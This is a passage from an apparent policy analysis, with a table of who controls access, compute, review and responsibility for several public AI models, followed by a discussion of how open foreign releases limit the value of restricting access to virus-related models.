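| Zhejiang (satellites) | The laboratory, presumably | The laboratory and ADA Space | The laboratory, presumably | Not public | The laboratory and its founders, presumably |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Anyone | Anyone | Nobody | The laboratory before release, then each user | Each user |
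| Apertus | Anyone | Anyone | Nobody | The developers before release, then each user | Each user |
| RAISE | Each project, presumably | Public and private computing centres | Grant reviewers | Not settled | The European Commission |

None of these institutions appears to have published a procedure for reviewing dangerous biological questions from approved users, so a country that wanted its public laboratory to guard a hazardous virus model could not simply copy one of them.

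The Chinese and Swiss releases also limit what American custody can achieve. If an Office of Science laboratory restricts access to a virus model and a foreign laboratory publishes an equally good one six months later, the guards and filters will have delayed public access by six months. That might be enough time to prepare a vaccine or improve the screening of DNA orders. If no foreign laboratory has the data to build such a model, the advantage could last for years. Custody is therefore most useful for models that depend on rare measurements, and least useful for those that anyone could build from published papers and weights that a company has released for free.
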